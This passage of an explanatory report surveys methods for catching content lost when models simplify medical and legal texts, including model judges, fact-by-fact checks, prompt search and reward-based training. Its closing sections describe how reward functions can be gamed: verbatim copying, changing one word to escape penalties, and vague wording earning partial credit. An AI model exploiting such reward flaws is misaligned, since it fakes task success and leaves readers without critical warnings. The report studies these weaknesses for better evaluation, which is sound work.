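| Rewrite B plus "Most bile leaks heal on their own." | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 |

The one-sentence rewrite gets a perfect result on the first check, although it mentions neither liver failure nor blood thinners. The first check also misses the change from "liver failure" to "liver problems", because if 1 in 100 patients have liver failure, then some people have liver problems. The reverse check catches the change because "liver problems" could mean something much milder.

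Dropped exceptions are harder to detect. Rewrite A tells every patient to stop taking blood thinners five days before surgery. That includes patients whose cardiologist hasn't advised otherwise, so Rewrite A logically entails the original rule. A model that checks the rule and its exception as one claim could therefore miss the omission. Listing the exception as a separate claim, such as "Your heart doctor may tell you not to stop," is safer. The first check can also help, because the original doesn't support an instruction without exceptions.

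Additions get more attention than omissions, as the SimpleText competition shows. In 2026 it had a separate task for detecting errors in machine-simplified text, with five categories, none of which covers missing facts: leaked instructions, two kinds of excess content, repetition and failed output. Condrey's system for this task took a sentence from the original as the premise and checked whether a sentence from the rewrite followed from it.

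### Finding what GPT-4 left out

For *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of randomized medical trials. Two trained annotators independently compared each simplified abstract with its original, imagining a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial. For each important loss of information, they wrote a question that the simplified text did not fully answer, then answered it from the original.

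The annotators wrote 1,000 questions, even though the simplified texts were only about 13% shorter than the originals. The information was missing in 25.9% of cases, and in the other 74.1% it had become vague or lost its original meaning. For example, one abstract reported that exercise with electrical muscle stimulation improved the function of an artery in the arm. GPT-4 wrote that it improved "arm function", which a reader could take to mean a stronger arm. A score based only on missing topics would not detect most of these distortions.

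Many of the losses may matter little to patients. About 42% concerned the trial's methods and only 3.5% its conclusions. But 17% of the questions were about amounts, such as the dose of a drug. The annotators also didn't record every lost number, because they were told to focus on what a patient would find important.

Trienes and colleagues then tried to find the losses automatically. A language model split each original sentence into small facts, and an entailment model checked each fact against the simplified text. If the simplified text neither entailed nor contradicted the fact, a language model wrote a question about it. This method found 42.9% of the annotators' questions at least in part, compared with 31.5% when GPT-4 did the whole task from a single prompt. It also raised more false alarms, because the simplified text already answered 25.5% of its questions, compared with 8.5% of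 GPT-4's.

A tool that misses more than half of the losses can't be used to approve a consent form, but the test was stricter than the results suggest. The annotators often disagreed about exactly which words contained a loss, so even a second person would not have found all of the first person's questions. The models are also several years old. The basic design is still useful for pointing a reviewer to possible omissions.

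### Asking questions about the text

Other scores use questions to compare the two texts. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) introduces one for plain-language summaries of medical research. Software picks key phrases from each sentence of the summary, writes questions that those phrases answer, and discards any that can't be answered from the summary. Another model then answers the remaining questions from the original. The closer its answers are to the phrases in the summary, the higher the score.

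PlainQAFact also handles added explanations, which a simple comparison with the original would wrongly flag. In 200 summaries written by people, annotators classified 44% of the sentences as explanations, and the abstracts did not directly support about two-thirds of those. PlainQAFact therefore first predicts whether a sentence simplifies the source or adds an explanation. For explanations, it looks for answers in medical reference works as well as the abstract.

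You and Guo tested whether the score distinguished correct summaries from incorrect ones. They report the area under the curve, the chance that a correct summary scores higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Summaries | PlainQAFact | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| PlainFact: human-written, with errors added by GPT-4o | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| CELLS: human-written, with errors added by GPT-4o | 93.8% | 99.3% |
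| FareBio: written by seven language models | 66.1% | 75.7% |

The last row is closest to practice because nobody added the errors deliberately. PlainQAFact's result there is so uncertain that it could be no better than guessing. You and Guo attribute the drop largely to the data, which included only 33 incorrect summaries and had incomplete labels. They also acknowledge that errors added by GPT-4o may have features that real errors lack, which would make the first two results too favorable.

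Even a perfect result would not show that PlainQAFact can find omissions, because all its questions come from the summary. To find omissions, the questions have to come from the original and the answers from the rewrite. According to You and Guo, an older score called QuestEval does this. Their results for it concern false statements, however, so they don't show how well it finds omissions.

Question-based scores focus on names and noun phrases, as Trienes and colleagues note, and this is another weakness for legal text. Software that looks for key phrases would probably pick "five days" from the instruction about blood thinners, but could easily write no question about "unless". If it writes a bad question, later steps can't repair it.

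### Testing scores with planted changes

The most direct way to test whether a score detects lost content is to remove some and see whether the score falls. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study of scores for summaries, describes several such tests. One starts with an empty text and adds the summary's sentences one at a time, and a sound score should keep rising. Another has a model shorten the summary without removing content, and the score should stay the same. Together, these tests distinguish sensitivity to content from sensitivity to length, which is a known weakness of overlap scores.

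APPLS, an earlier set of tests for plain-language summaries, changes human-written summaries according to fixed rules. You and Guo conclude from it that common scores can verify content taken from the source but not added explanations, and that language models prompted as judges react only weakly to false details in those explanations. They borrowed its method of replacing a disease or virus with a related but different one. PlainQAFact did better than the other automatic scores they tested on the CELLS summaries. You and Guo object that APPLS's rules can produce incoherent or implausible text. A score that detects such text might still miss lost detail in a fluent sentence, such as one that says only "liver problems".

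For consent forms and contracts, a more relevant test would be to delete one condition or exception at a time from an otherwise complete rewrite and see how much the score drops. If removing "unless your heart doctor says otherwise" barely changes the score, the score is unsuitable for checking patient instructions.

### Counting claims

Coverage measures omissions most directly because it starts from the original's claims. *TracSum* (2025), a test for medical summaries, uses a similar measure called claim recall. A model splits a text into single factual statements, and an entailment model scores each statement 1 if the new text entails it and 0 if not. The final score is the average.

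*TracSum* takes its claims from a reference summary. For a consent form, the claims should come from the original, because any fact missing from the reference summary would otherwise not be counted. Checking small units also seems more accurate than judging a whole text at once. When You and Guo scored entire summaries instead of single sentences, PlainQAFact's result on the PlainFact summaries fell from 96.4% to 84.7%.

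Even with an agreed list of claims, coverage depends on how the checker treats partial losses. In Rewrite A, two of the six facts are complete, two are damaged (the risk of liver failure and the instruction about blood thinners) and two are missing. A strict checker counts only the complete facts, while a lenient one also counts the damaged ones. A third option is to give each damaged fact half a point.

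The checker can also give more weight to material facts. Suppose the two facts about bile leaks have a weight of 1 each, and the other four have a weight of 3 each because a patient who misses them could die or be harmed. The total weight is then 14, and the strict result is 2 ÷ 14.

| Counting method | All facts equal | Serious facts weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: complete facts only | 33% | 14% |
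| Half a point for damaged facts | 50% | 36% |
| Lenient: full credit for damaged facts | 67% | 57% |

The same 30 words can therefore score from 14% to 67%. Strict counting is better for material facts, because a patient who reads about "liver problems" has not been warned about liver failure. The weights are harder to defend because they depend on the reader. For a patient who has no cirrhosis and takes no blood thinners, two of the serious facts are irrelevant, and the strict weighted score rises to 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

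Even with weights, average coverage can stay high when a rewrite omits a dangerous fact. If Rewrite B lost only the fact that liver failure can be fatal, its coverage would still be 83%, or 79% with the weights. A single omission lowers coverage even less in a longer document. In a consent form with 200 equally weighted claims, the same omission would leave coverage at 99.5%.

*PlainMedScale* (2026), a collection of medical texts simplified to several levels, describes setting a threshold for completeness as challenging, because how much a text may leave out depends on its purpose. A pass mark of 95% could reject a rewrite that dropped a few trivial details and accept one that dropped the risk of death. The checker should instead list any missing material claims, and a single one should be enough to send the rewrite back.

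## Why do model judges miss omissions, and what helps?

People can ask another language model to list the claims a rewrite has lost. This model judge receives the source, the rewrite and a question such as "Is anything important missing?" Most research on how well this works concerns clinical notes and summaries of patient records, which many hospitals already produce with language models.

Omissions are common in these documents. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five invented statements, and a study in which 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions rates as low as 3–4% from more controlled tests. Rates vary widely partly because a note is supposed to leave things out, so someone has to decide which absences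 are errors.

### 500 notes with one planted error each

The most detailed test of model judges is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026). Lead author Sebastian Fox is a physician at Composo, which builds evaluation software, and the team designed one of the two methods the study favors. The team has published its test notes, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

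The researchers needed notes known to lack a particular fact. They could not use clinicians' own notes as an answer key because, when they compared 98 of them with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one significant discrepancy. The two collections averaged about seven and 11 per note. The researchers therefore had a language model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and corrected the notes to match. The consultations used actors, simulations or written scripts rather than real patients.

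The researchers made 500 pairs from the corrected notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an invented or altered one. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a check by other models, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. They graded each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and recorded whether the note still contained none of it, a fragment, or a full restatement elsewhere.

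### Eight judges

Fox and colleagues built eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. A judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it assessed each note either once or eight times with the results combined. All the judges ran on GPT-5.4, since superseded, with reasoning turned off to reflect the cost and time limits of everyday use.

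The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its correct version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

In practice, a judge sees a single note, without a correct version to compare it with, and must decide whether to flag it. The judge that ranked omissions best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct ones.

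Changing the prompt mostly made the judges flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. One change to the prompt for Composo's own commercial judge did help. The prompt contained a rule that omissions are not errors. Deleting the rule brought no improvement, but replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, which is still high for routine use.

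### An omission leaves nothing to point at

Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because of the question they are asked. A judge can check an invented statement by looking for support for it in the transcript. But "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look up, because an omission leaves no sentence to check.

They base this partly on an earlier experiment. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. In one respect this task is closer to simplification than a clinical note is, because the second text is supposed to contain everything in the first.

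The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which penalizes both missed lines and lines wrongly reported as missing. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 71.2 and 69.6. Claude scored 96.0 on number sequences but only 40.0 on code changes. Additions were much easier to find. When the researchers inserted lines into the poems instead of removing them, all three models they tested scored about 99.5.

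Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each piece of text to others. When a line is missing, the model has nothing there to relate to. In support of this, Claude's average score (without extended reasoning) rose from 66.9 to 83.3 when the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line was missing. A reviewer can't use this remedy, because they would need to know where the gaps are to mark them.

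Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to find one lost exception in an otherwise good rewrite. But these models date from early 2025, and several generations have followed. The task also differs from simplification. A simple text-comparison program could have solved it because the remaining lines were unchanged, but no such program can compare a contract with a plain-language version in which every sentence is new.

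### Checking one fact at a time

The remedy is to replace the open question with a narrow one about each fact. A program first lists the facts in the source, without access to the simplified text, and then checks whether the simplified text conveys each one.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to evaluate summaries of doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 listed the facts and marked each as present or omitted, counting even the loss of "severe" from "severe pain" as an omission. Each omission then received a penalty of 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on its importance. An omission could also receive a high penalty if the missing fact was the only evidence for a possible diagnosis, even an unlikely one. For example, the fact that a patient ate iceberg lettuce is normally trivial, but it matters if nothing else points to a Listeria infection. The US Supreme Court's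 "total mix" test for shareholders similarly makes a fact's importance depend on what else the reader knows. Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts and broadly agreed with MED-OMIT's judgments.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of fact-by-fact checking. The first is a pipeline in which Claude Opus 5 lists the transcript's facts, GPT-5.5 removes weak ones and grades the rest, and GPT-5.4 checks each remaining fact against the note. It flags a note if any critical fact is absent. The second is a single prompt, written by a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It worked poorly until the researchers turned on the model's reasoning, which let the judge follow the instruction. This version flags a note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least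 two of three runs.

The table compares them with two ordinary judges, which used one general question about accuracy and completeness.

| Method | Ranking, added or altered content | Ranking, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges (GPT-5.4) | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
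| Single prompt with reasoning (GPT-5.4) | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.961 | 0.683 | 19.9% | 2.1% |

Both methods miss most notes with an omission. They do better on critical facts, where the pipeline catches 39.7% and the single prompt catches 58.9%. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score. The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, so it needs a separate accuracy check.

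The Gemini result complicates the claim that the question is the main problem. An ordinary judge running on Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close to the pipeline when asked one general question. Flagging every score below 10 would have caught 44.9% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%. The researchers found that threshold afterwards on the same notes, so it may not hold elsewhere, and they could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning. Still, the choice of model seems to matter about as much as the method. But Gemini remained far better at ranking additions than omissions. On a subset of the notes, the pipeline also ranked omissions better than an ordinary judge, even when Gemini did the checking.

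A list of facts helps a model judge detect omissions only a little unless the judge gives a separate verdict on each fact. On that same subset, GPT-5.4's score for ranking omissions rose from 0.570 without a list to 0.634 with one when it still gave a single overall score, and to 0.786 when it judged each fact separately. Averaging those verdicts loses most of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Correct notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

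Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Because Fox was the reviewer, this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

On notes from commercial products, both methods raised far more false alarms. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes in which reviewers had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers overlooked. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of notes in which reviewers had found no error. Anyone who adopts such a judge therefore has to set its threshold using their own documents.

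### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. For instance, the examination section may leave out a finding that the doctor's conclusion still mentions. Of the 57 such notes in the test set, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), barely above its false-alarm rate.

In 55 of the 61 cases the researchers built, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading, so a reader who looked in the expected place would miss it. This weakens the argument that a judge should pass these notes because the fact is still there. A consent form, for example, might drop a warning about death from the list of risks but keep it in a paragraph on insurance. A patient who read only the risks would miss the warning, even though a check of the whole document would find it.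 Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

### Which facts are important?

A rule about critical facts depends on grading them consistently, which models don't do by default. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same 171 details, the models' agreement had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66 on 683 details. That test also used a different pair of models and more details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

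Graders using the rubric first consider whether the next clinician would plausibly do something different if the error stood. If not, they consider whether the error removes a safety net, such as an allergy warning, and then whether it weakens the record. An independent clinician who graded 12 findings with the rubric matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade off on the other three. The pipeline's grades were less reliable. Fox re-graded ten facts that the pipeline had called critical and agreed on only one at first, then on six after considering the context.

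People and models can also agree that a text is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on chatbot answers to medical questions. When both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, determined whether the omissions matched. In one example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model judge listed the missing content as symptoms that mean the patient should stop and seek care.

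The judges' scores barely separated complete answers from incomplete ones, scoring 0.49 to 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers. More detailed rubrics and worked examples made the judges flag more answers but did not make them better at identifying the incomplete ones. However, a chatbot's answer has no source text, so these judges had to decide from general knowledge what belonged in it. Much of that difficulty goes away with a simplified consent form or contract, because the judge can compare it with the original.

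Lin and colleagues' system learns what is important from 5,000 hospital admissions with clinician-written summaries, instead of asking a model to judge. It learns to predict which sentences from the record a clinician would have used. A model then checks whether a new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which method had flagged them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from this system, compared with 3.3 from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance.

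For consent forms, this approach has a similar weakness to the professional standard, because it treats what clinicians customarily include as what matters. If hospitals' past plain-language forms seldom mentioned the extra risk for patients with cirrhosis, a system trained on them would learn to treat that risk as unimportant.

### How well do people catch omissions?

Human reviewers miss many omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The physicians caught a similar share of planted factual errors, so unlike the model judges, they were not especially bad at catching omissions. In another study Fox and colleagues cite, individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports. That task is easier because a missing word often leaves a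 visible gap in the sentence.

Having the source at hand seems to help. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, Bedi and colleagues found that clinicians caught 50.4% of omissions on their own. With a tool that highlighted important source sentences that seemed to be missing from the summary, they caught 60.3% and took no longer. Counting the tool's highlights as well raises the figure to 79.0%, which suggests that clinicians passed over some omissions the tool had highlighted.

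The tool gives each source sentence one score for importance and another for whether the summary covers it, and highlights sentences that pass both thresholds. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds so that the tool should miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average. They show that the two thresholds have to be set together, because adding a second filter later can hide omissions the first had caught. The tool highlighted about 90% of the omissions GPT-5 had identified. To do so, it highlighted 26–29% of the source for radiology reports and consultation transcripts. It highlighted 62–72% for longer documents with highly condensed summaries, which saves a reviewer little reading.

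### From clinical notes to consent forms and contracts

None of these studies tested simplified consent forms or contracts, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results there.

Omissions should be easier to check for in a simplified consent form than in a consultation note. Most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so a judge that reports every missing fact is useless. When Fox and colleagues extended their pipeline's rule to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the correct notes. A simplified consent form is supposed to keep its supporting facts, so many flags of this kind would be justified. About 90% of the pipeline's cost went on listing and grading the source's facts, which a hospital would need to do only once per form. A clinician or lawyer could also correct the list before anyone used it, whereas every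 consultation needs a new list.

Omissions are harder to catch when the text has also been reworded. Fox and colleagues deleted facts from clinical notes but left the rest unchanged. Trienes and colleagues found that when GPT-4 simplifies text, it more often makes a fact vague than removes it. The most similar deletions in the clinical notes are those that left a fragment of the fact behind. The single prompt caught only 27.9% of these, compared with 53.3% of the facts that were removed completely. Legal exceptions may be even harder to check, because a checker has to notice both whether an exception is there and which rule it belongs to.

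### Rewrite A, one fact at a time

A judge that checks only for unsupported statements will find little wrong with Rewrite A of the invented liver-surgery passage. A fact-by-fact check instead starts from the facts in the original and treats the exception about the cardiologist's advice as a separate item.

| Does the rewrite state that... | Answer | Nearest words in Rewrite A |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 in 100 patients have a bile leak? | Yes | "About 5 in 100 people have a bile leak" |
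| a leak may need a drain or another operation? | Yes | "may need a drain or another operation" |
| about 1 in 100 patients have liver failure? | No | "Some people have liver problems" |
| liver failure can be fatal? | No | None |
| liver failure is more likely with cirrhosis? | No | None |
| patients should stop blood thinners five days before surgery? | Yes | "Stop your blood thinners five days before surgery" |
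| a cardiologist may advise otherwise? | No | None |

All four missing facts would count as critical under a rubric based on whether an omission might change a patient's decision or lead to harm. Any one of them would be enough to flag the rewrite, and whoever corrects it knows what to put back.

The check needs specific questions. "Does the rewrite mention liver complications?" would get a yes for "liver problems", so the question has to include the number and the severity. Even then, a checker may be lenient about partial matches. Lin and colleagues asked how fully a summary covered each of 300 sentences from patient records. Two clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65, but GPT-5-mini agreed with them at only 0.45 and 0.41. Asking the checker to quote the nearest words, as in the table, makes it easier for a human reviewer to catch a lenient verdict.

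## How can models be prompted or trained to keep material content?

Telling a model to keep everything important often isn't enough. ChatGPT-4o shortened the Korean liver-surgery forms by 30% despite a prompt to retain all essential information. Developers can also search for a better prompt, train the model, or check each rewrite and send it back for repair. All three methods require a way to measure lost content, and a model optimized against that measure will also learn to exploit the measure's flaws.

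### How Google refined its prompt

Guidroz and colleagues found the prompt for the rewrites in Google's reader trial through an automated search, published in May 2025 and run on Gemini models that Google has since replaced. They used 123 short texts averaging 62 words, slightly longer than the invented liver-surgery passage. Each round had four steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the texts using the current prompt.
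2. Gemini Ultra rated how easy each rewrite was to read, from 1 to 10. The researchers had tuned this rater against human ratings of 129 pairs of texts.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro split each original into claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, listed any claims the rewrite had added, and classified the errors.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro revised the prompt in light of the results.

The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores were no longer improving. They picked the final prompt by hand from the best ones and added four short examples.

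The third step compares the texts claim by claim in both directions, so it can find omissions as well as additions. It sorts errors into eight types, each with a weight.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| A whole claim is missing | 2 |
| A claim has become less specific | 1 |
| A nuance or connotation is lost | 2 |
| The rewrite adds something false | 4 |
| The rewrite adds something off topic | 1 |
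| A claim has become factually wrong | 4 |
| A claim's meaning has changed significantly | 3 |
| A claim's meaning has changed slightly | 1 |

A rewrite's error score is the sum of its weights divided by 10, and the prompt's score is:

average readability rating − average error score

### What a missing fact costs

The calculations in this part are illustrations and don't come from Guidroz and colleagues. A missing claim has a weight of 2, so it is penalized by the equivalent of 0.2 of a readability point. The penalty is the same for a claim that an operation can be fatal as for a claim about where patients can park.

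For Rewrite A of the liver-surgery passage, a careful rater might record these errors:

- "Liver failure" in 1 of 100 patients became "liver problems" in "some people", a significant change of meaning (3).
- The risk of death is missing (2).
- The higher risk with cirrhosis is missing (2).
- The instruction about blood thinners lost its exception and so became less specific (1).

The weights add up to 8, so Rewrite A loses 0.8 points. Rewrite B has no errors. If the readability rater gave Rewrite A an 8 and Rewrite B a 7, Rewrite A would win by 7.2 to 7. A stricter rater might call the blood-thinner instruction factually wrong, because it is wrong for some patients. The deduction would then be 1.1 points, and Rewrite B would win by 7 to 6.9, so the choice between a safe rewrite and a dangerous one could depend on how the rater labels a single error.

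The formula also treats short and long texts differently, because the penalty grows with each error while the readability score is capped at 10. A rewrite of a long consent form that omitted 50 claims would lose 10 points, more than the whole readability scale. A 62-word text has only a few claims to lose, so a prompt search on such texts gives relatively little weight to keeping content.

Guidroz and colleagues set the weights using their own judgment of how serious each error is. They don't report how many claims the first and final prompts lost, so it is unclear how much the 824 rounds improved completeness. The finished system still described a 9% response rate for solid tumors as a success rate "overall". Model judges miss many omissions, and a long search can favor prompts whose errors the judge overlooks.

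### Learning from human rewrites

In supervised training, a model learns from original texts paired with human rewrites. It predicts each rewrite one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts it to make the human's choices more likely. If the human left out a fact, the model learns to leave out similar facts.

Knappich, Razniewski and Friedrich (2023), in *BoschAI @ PLABA 2023*, trained Llama 2, an early open model, on PLABA, a collection of 750 biomedical abstracts with plain-language versions. PLABA's annotators were instructed to omit sentences irrelevant to consumers, so some omissions are deliberate. Smaller details are also missing. In one original, patients took 5 to 120 mg of the drug prednisone, but the human version explains what prednisone is without mentioning the doses. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to omit doses, even from a patient's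 instructions.

The researchers worried more about the opposite problem, copying. More than half of the original's tokens reappear in the human version, so training mostly teaches the model to repeat the original. After ordinary training, the smaller Llama 2 model changed about 28 characters per sentence, while the annotators changed about 90.

To encourage more editing, the researchers gave extra weight to the tokens that the annotators had changed:

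loss = sum of (weight × prediction error) over all tokens in the human version

A weight of 2.5 worked best for changed tokens, compared with a weight of 1 for unchanged tokens. For the larger Llama 2 model, the higher weight increased the number of characters changed from 33 to 60 and lowered the reading grade from 11.8 to 10.7.

The extra weight applies to good and bad edits alike. Suppose an original reads "Liver failure, which can be fatal, occurs in 1 of 100 patients" and the human version reads "Liver problems affect 1 of 100 patients." Counting whole words, "problems" and "affect" are two of the seven words, or 29% of the training signal. Giving each a weight of 2.5 raises their share to half. The model learns the harmful change to "problems" as strongly as the helpful change to "affect". The deleted warning gets no extra weight because none of its words appear in the human version,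 but the model still learns to omit it.

Training can also raise completeness just because the model changes less of the text. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation*, Chang, Huang and Chen (2026) trained ten older open models on PLABA without the extra weights. A model judge rated all ten models' outputs as more complete after training, but their reading grades all rose by at least 1.5. Gemma 2 27B's completeness score rose from 8.59 to 9.40, and its reading grade from 8.9 to 13.0.

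Chang and colleagues reprint human ratings of 18 entries in a 2024 competition based on PLABA. The ratings suggest that this conflict between completeness and simplicity is avoidable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the most complete entry scored 0.95 for completeness but only 0.49 for simplicity, while another scored 0.86 for completeness and 0.89 for simplicity.

Developers can also repair the training texts before using them. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of Thai clinical notes, used one model to draft the example notes and GPT-5.4 to check them against the transcript, remove unsupported statements and restore missing findings. The same method could restore the prednisone doses in a PLABA pair, although the repairing model would overlook some omissions.

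### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning can work without human rewrites. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several versions of a text, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes the versions that score above the group's average more likely.

A reward that measures only style does not train a model to keep facts. An extreme case is the reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026), which scores length, word variety and punctuation. Fifty different words in random order with one period would get the maximum score. The paper acknowledges that the reward does not measure medical correctness and that the method relies on earlier training for it.

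Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, measured how a readability reward affects content. They trained small models to answer patients' questions at about a sixth-grade level with few medical terms. They measured accuracy by having GPT-4o-mini take a multiple-choice test using the trained model's answer as its source. With the version of GRPO that most reduced medical terms, the reading level of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to requests for advice fell from grade 7.6 to 5.4, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. In one example, an answer about cholesterol drugs still named statins but merged the other classes of drugs into one vague sentence. A patient who can't tolerate statins would need to know about the others.

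Jeong, Park and Yu added a reward for preserving meaning. Their system, Re-RIGHT, which they present in *Right at My Level* (2026), rewrites texts for language learners in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They trained Qwen3-4B on Wikipedia articles, using eight rewrites of each text and three rewards:

- Vocabulary: the share of content words at or below the learner's level, minus the same share in the original. This reward counts double.
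- Meaning: software matches each original sentence with one to four sentences of the rewrite, and an entailment model compares them. A match earns 1 if each side entails the other, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The reward is the average.
- Coherence: a larger model rates how natural the rewrite sounds compared with the original.

In English, 81.6% of Re-RIGHT's content words were at or below the target level, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Re-RIGHT's meaning score was 80.8, compared with 76.1 for GPT-5.2 and 72.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model's prompt included an instruction not to omit anything. But the comparison favors Re-RIGHT, because it was the only model trained to optimize this kind of meaning score. No human readers judged the results.

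Jeong and colleagues also trained versions without one of the rewards. These are averages across the four languages.

| Version | Vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| No meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the meaning reward, the model used easier words but preserved much less meaning than before training. Its coherence score stayed the same, so a reader would have had little warning that meaning had been lost.

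### Vague wording, copying and shortness

A model can lose content and still score well on a reward for meaning. Re-RIGHT's entailment test gives a vague statement half credit because the original implies it. An ideal entailment model would give Rewrite A 1 for the bile leak, 0.5 for "liver problems" and 0.5 for the instruction without its exception, an average of 0.67. Rewrite B would get 1. Vocabulary has twice the weight of entailment, so Rewrite A could make up the difference if its share of easy words were about 17 percentage points higher.

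Re-RIGHT made this kind of error in a rewrite for beginners, where it changed the "Challenger disaster", in which an astronaut died, to the "Challenger problem". This is the same kind of substitution as "liver problems" for "liver failure", though Jeong and colleagues list it as a grammatical error.

The reward for copying a text word for word is almost as high as the reward for simplifying it. A copy scores 0 for vocabulary, 1 for meaning and up to 0.95 for coherence after a small penalty for repeating difficult words, for a total of up to 1.95. By a rough calculation from its published averages, Re-RIGHT's typical English rewrite would score about 2.1, with 0.47 for vocabulary and about 0.8 each for meaning and coherence. If vocabulary counted only once, copying would score higher than simplifying. This may be why Jeong and colleagues found that training was more stable with a high weight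 on vocabulary.

Re-RIGHT tries to discourage cutting by giving no reward for preserving meaning when a rewrite has fewer sentences than the original. But a model can still delete a clause such as "which can be fatal" without changing the number of sentences.

Rewards can also favor output that is too long. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained with SARI, which compares a rewrite's edits with those in a human version. Before training, the model often failed to stop writing. The overlong output frequently scored higher than the same output cut to a sensible length, because the extra words sometimes matched the human version.

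The researchers therefore subtracted 0.5 from the reward, which runs from 0 to 1, when the model copied the original exactly, unless the human version was also a copy. They also reduced the reward sharply when a rewrite was more than five words longer than the human version. During training, the share of outputs penalized for length fell from almost 50% to 0–5%. The model trained on English data also improved its SARI score on expert-written Catalan simplifications from 43.3 to 44.5. Versions trained on machine-translated Catalan or Spanish data did not improve significantly on that test.

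These penalties are easy to avoid. Changing one word is enough to escape the copying penalty, and no length penalty applies to a rewrite that is too short. The length penalty can even punish a rewrite for keeping a warning. It multiplies the reward by:

e^(−4 × extra words ÷ words in the human version)

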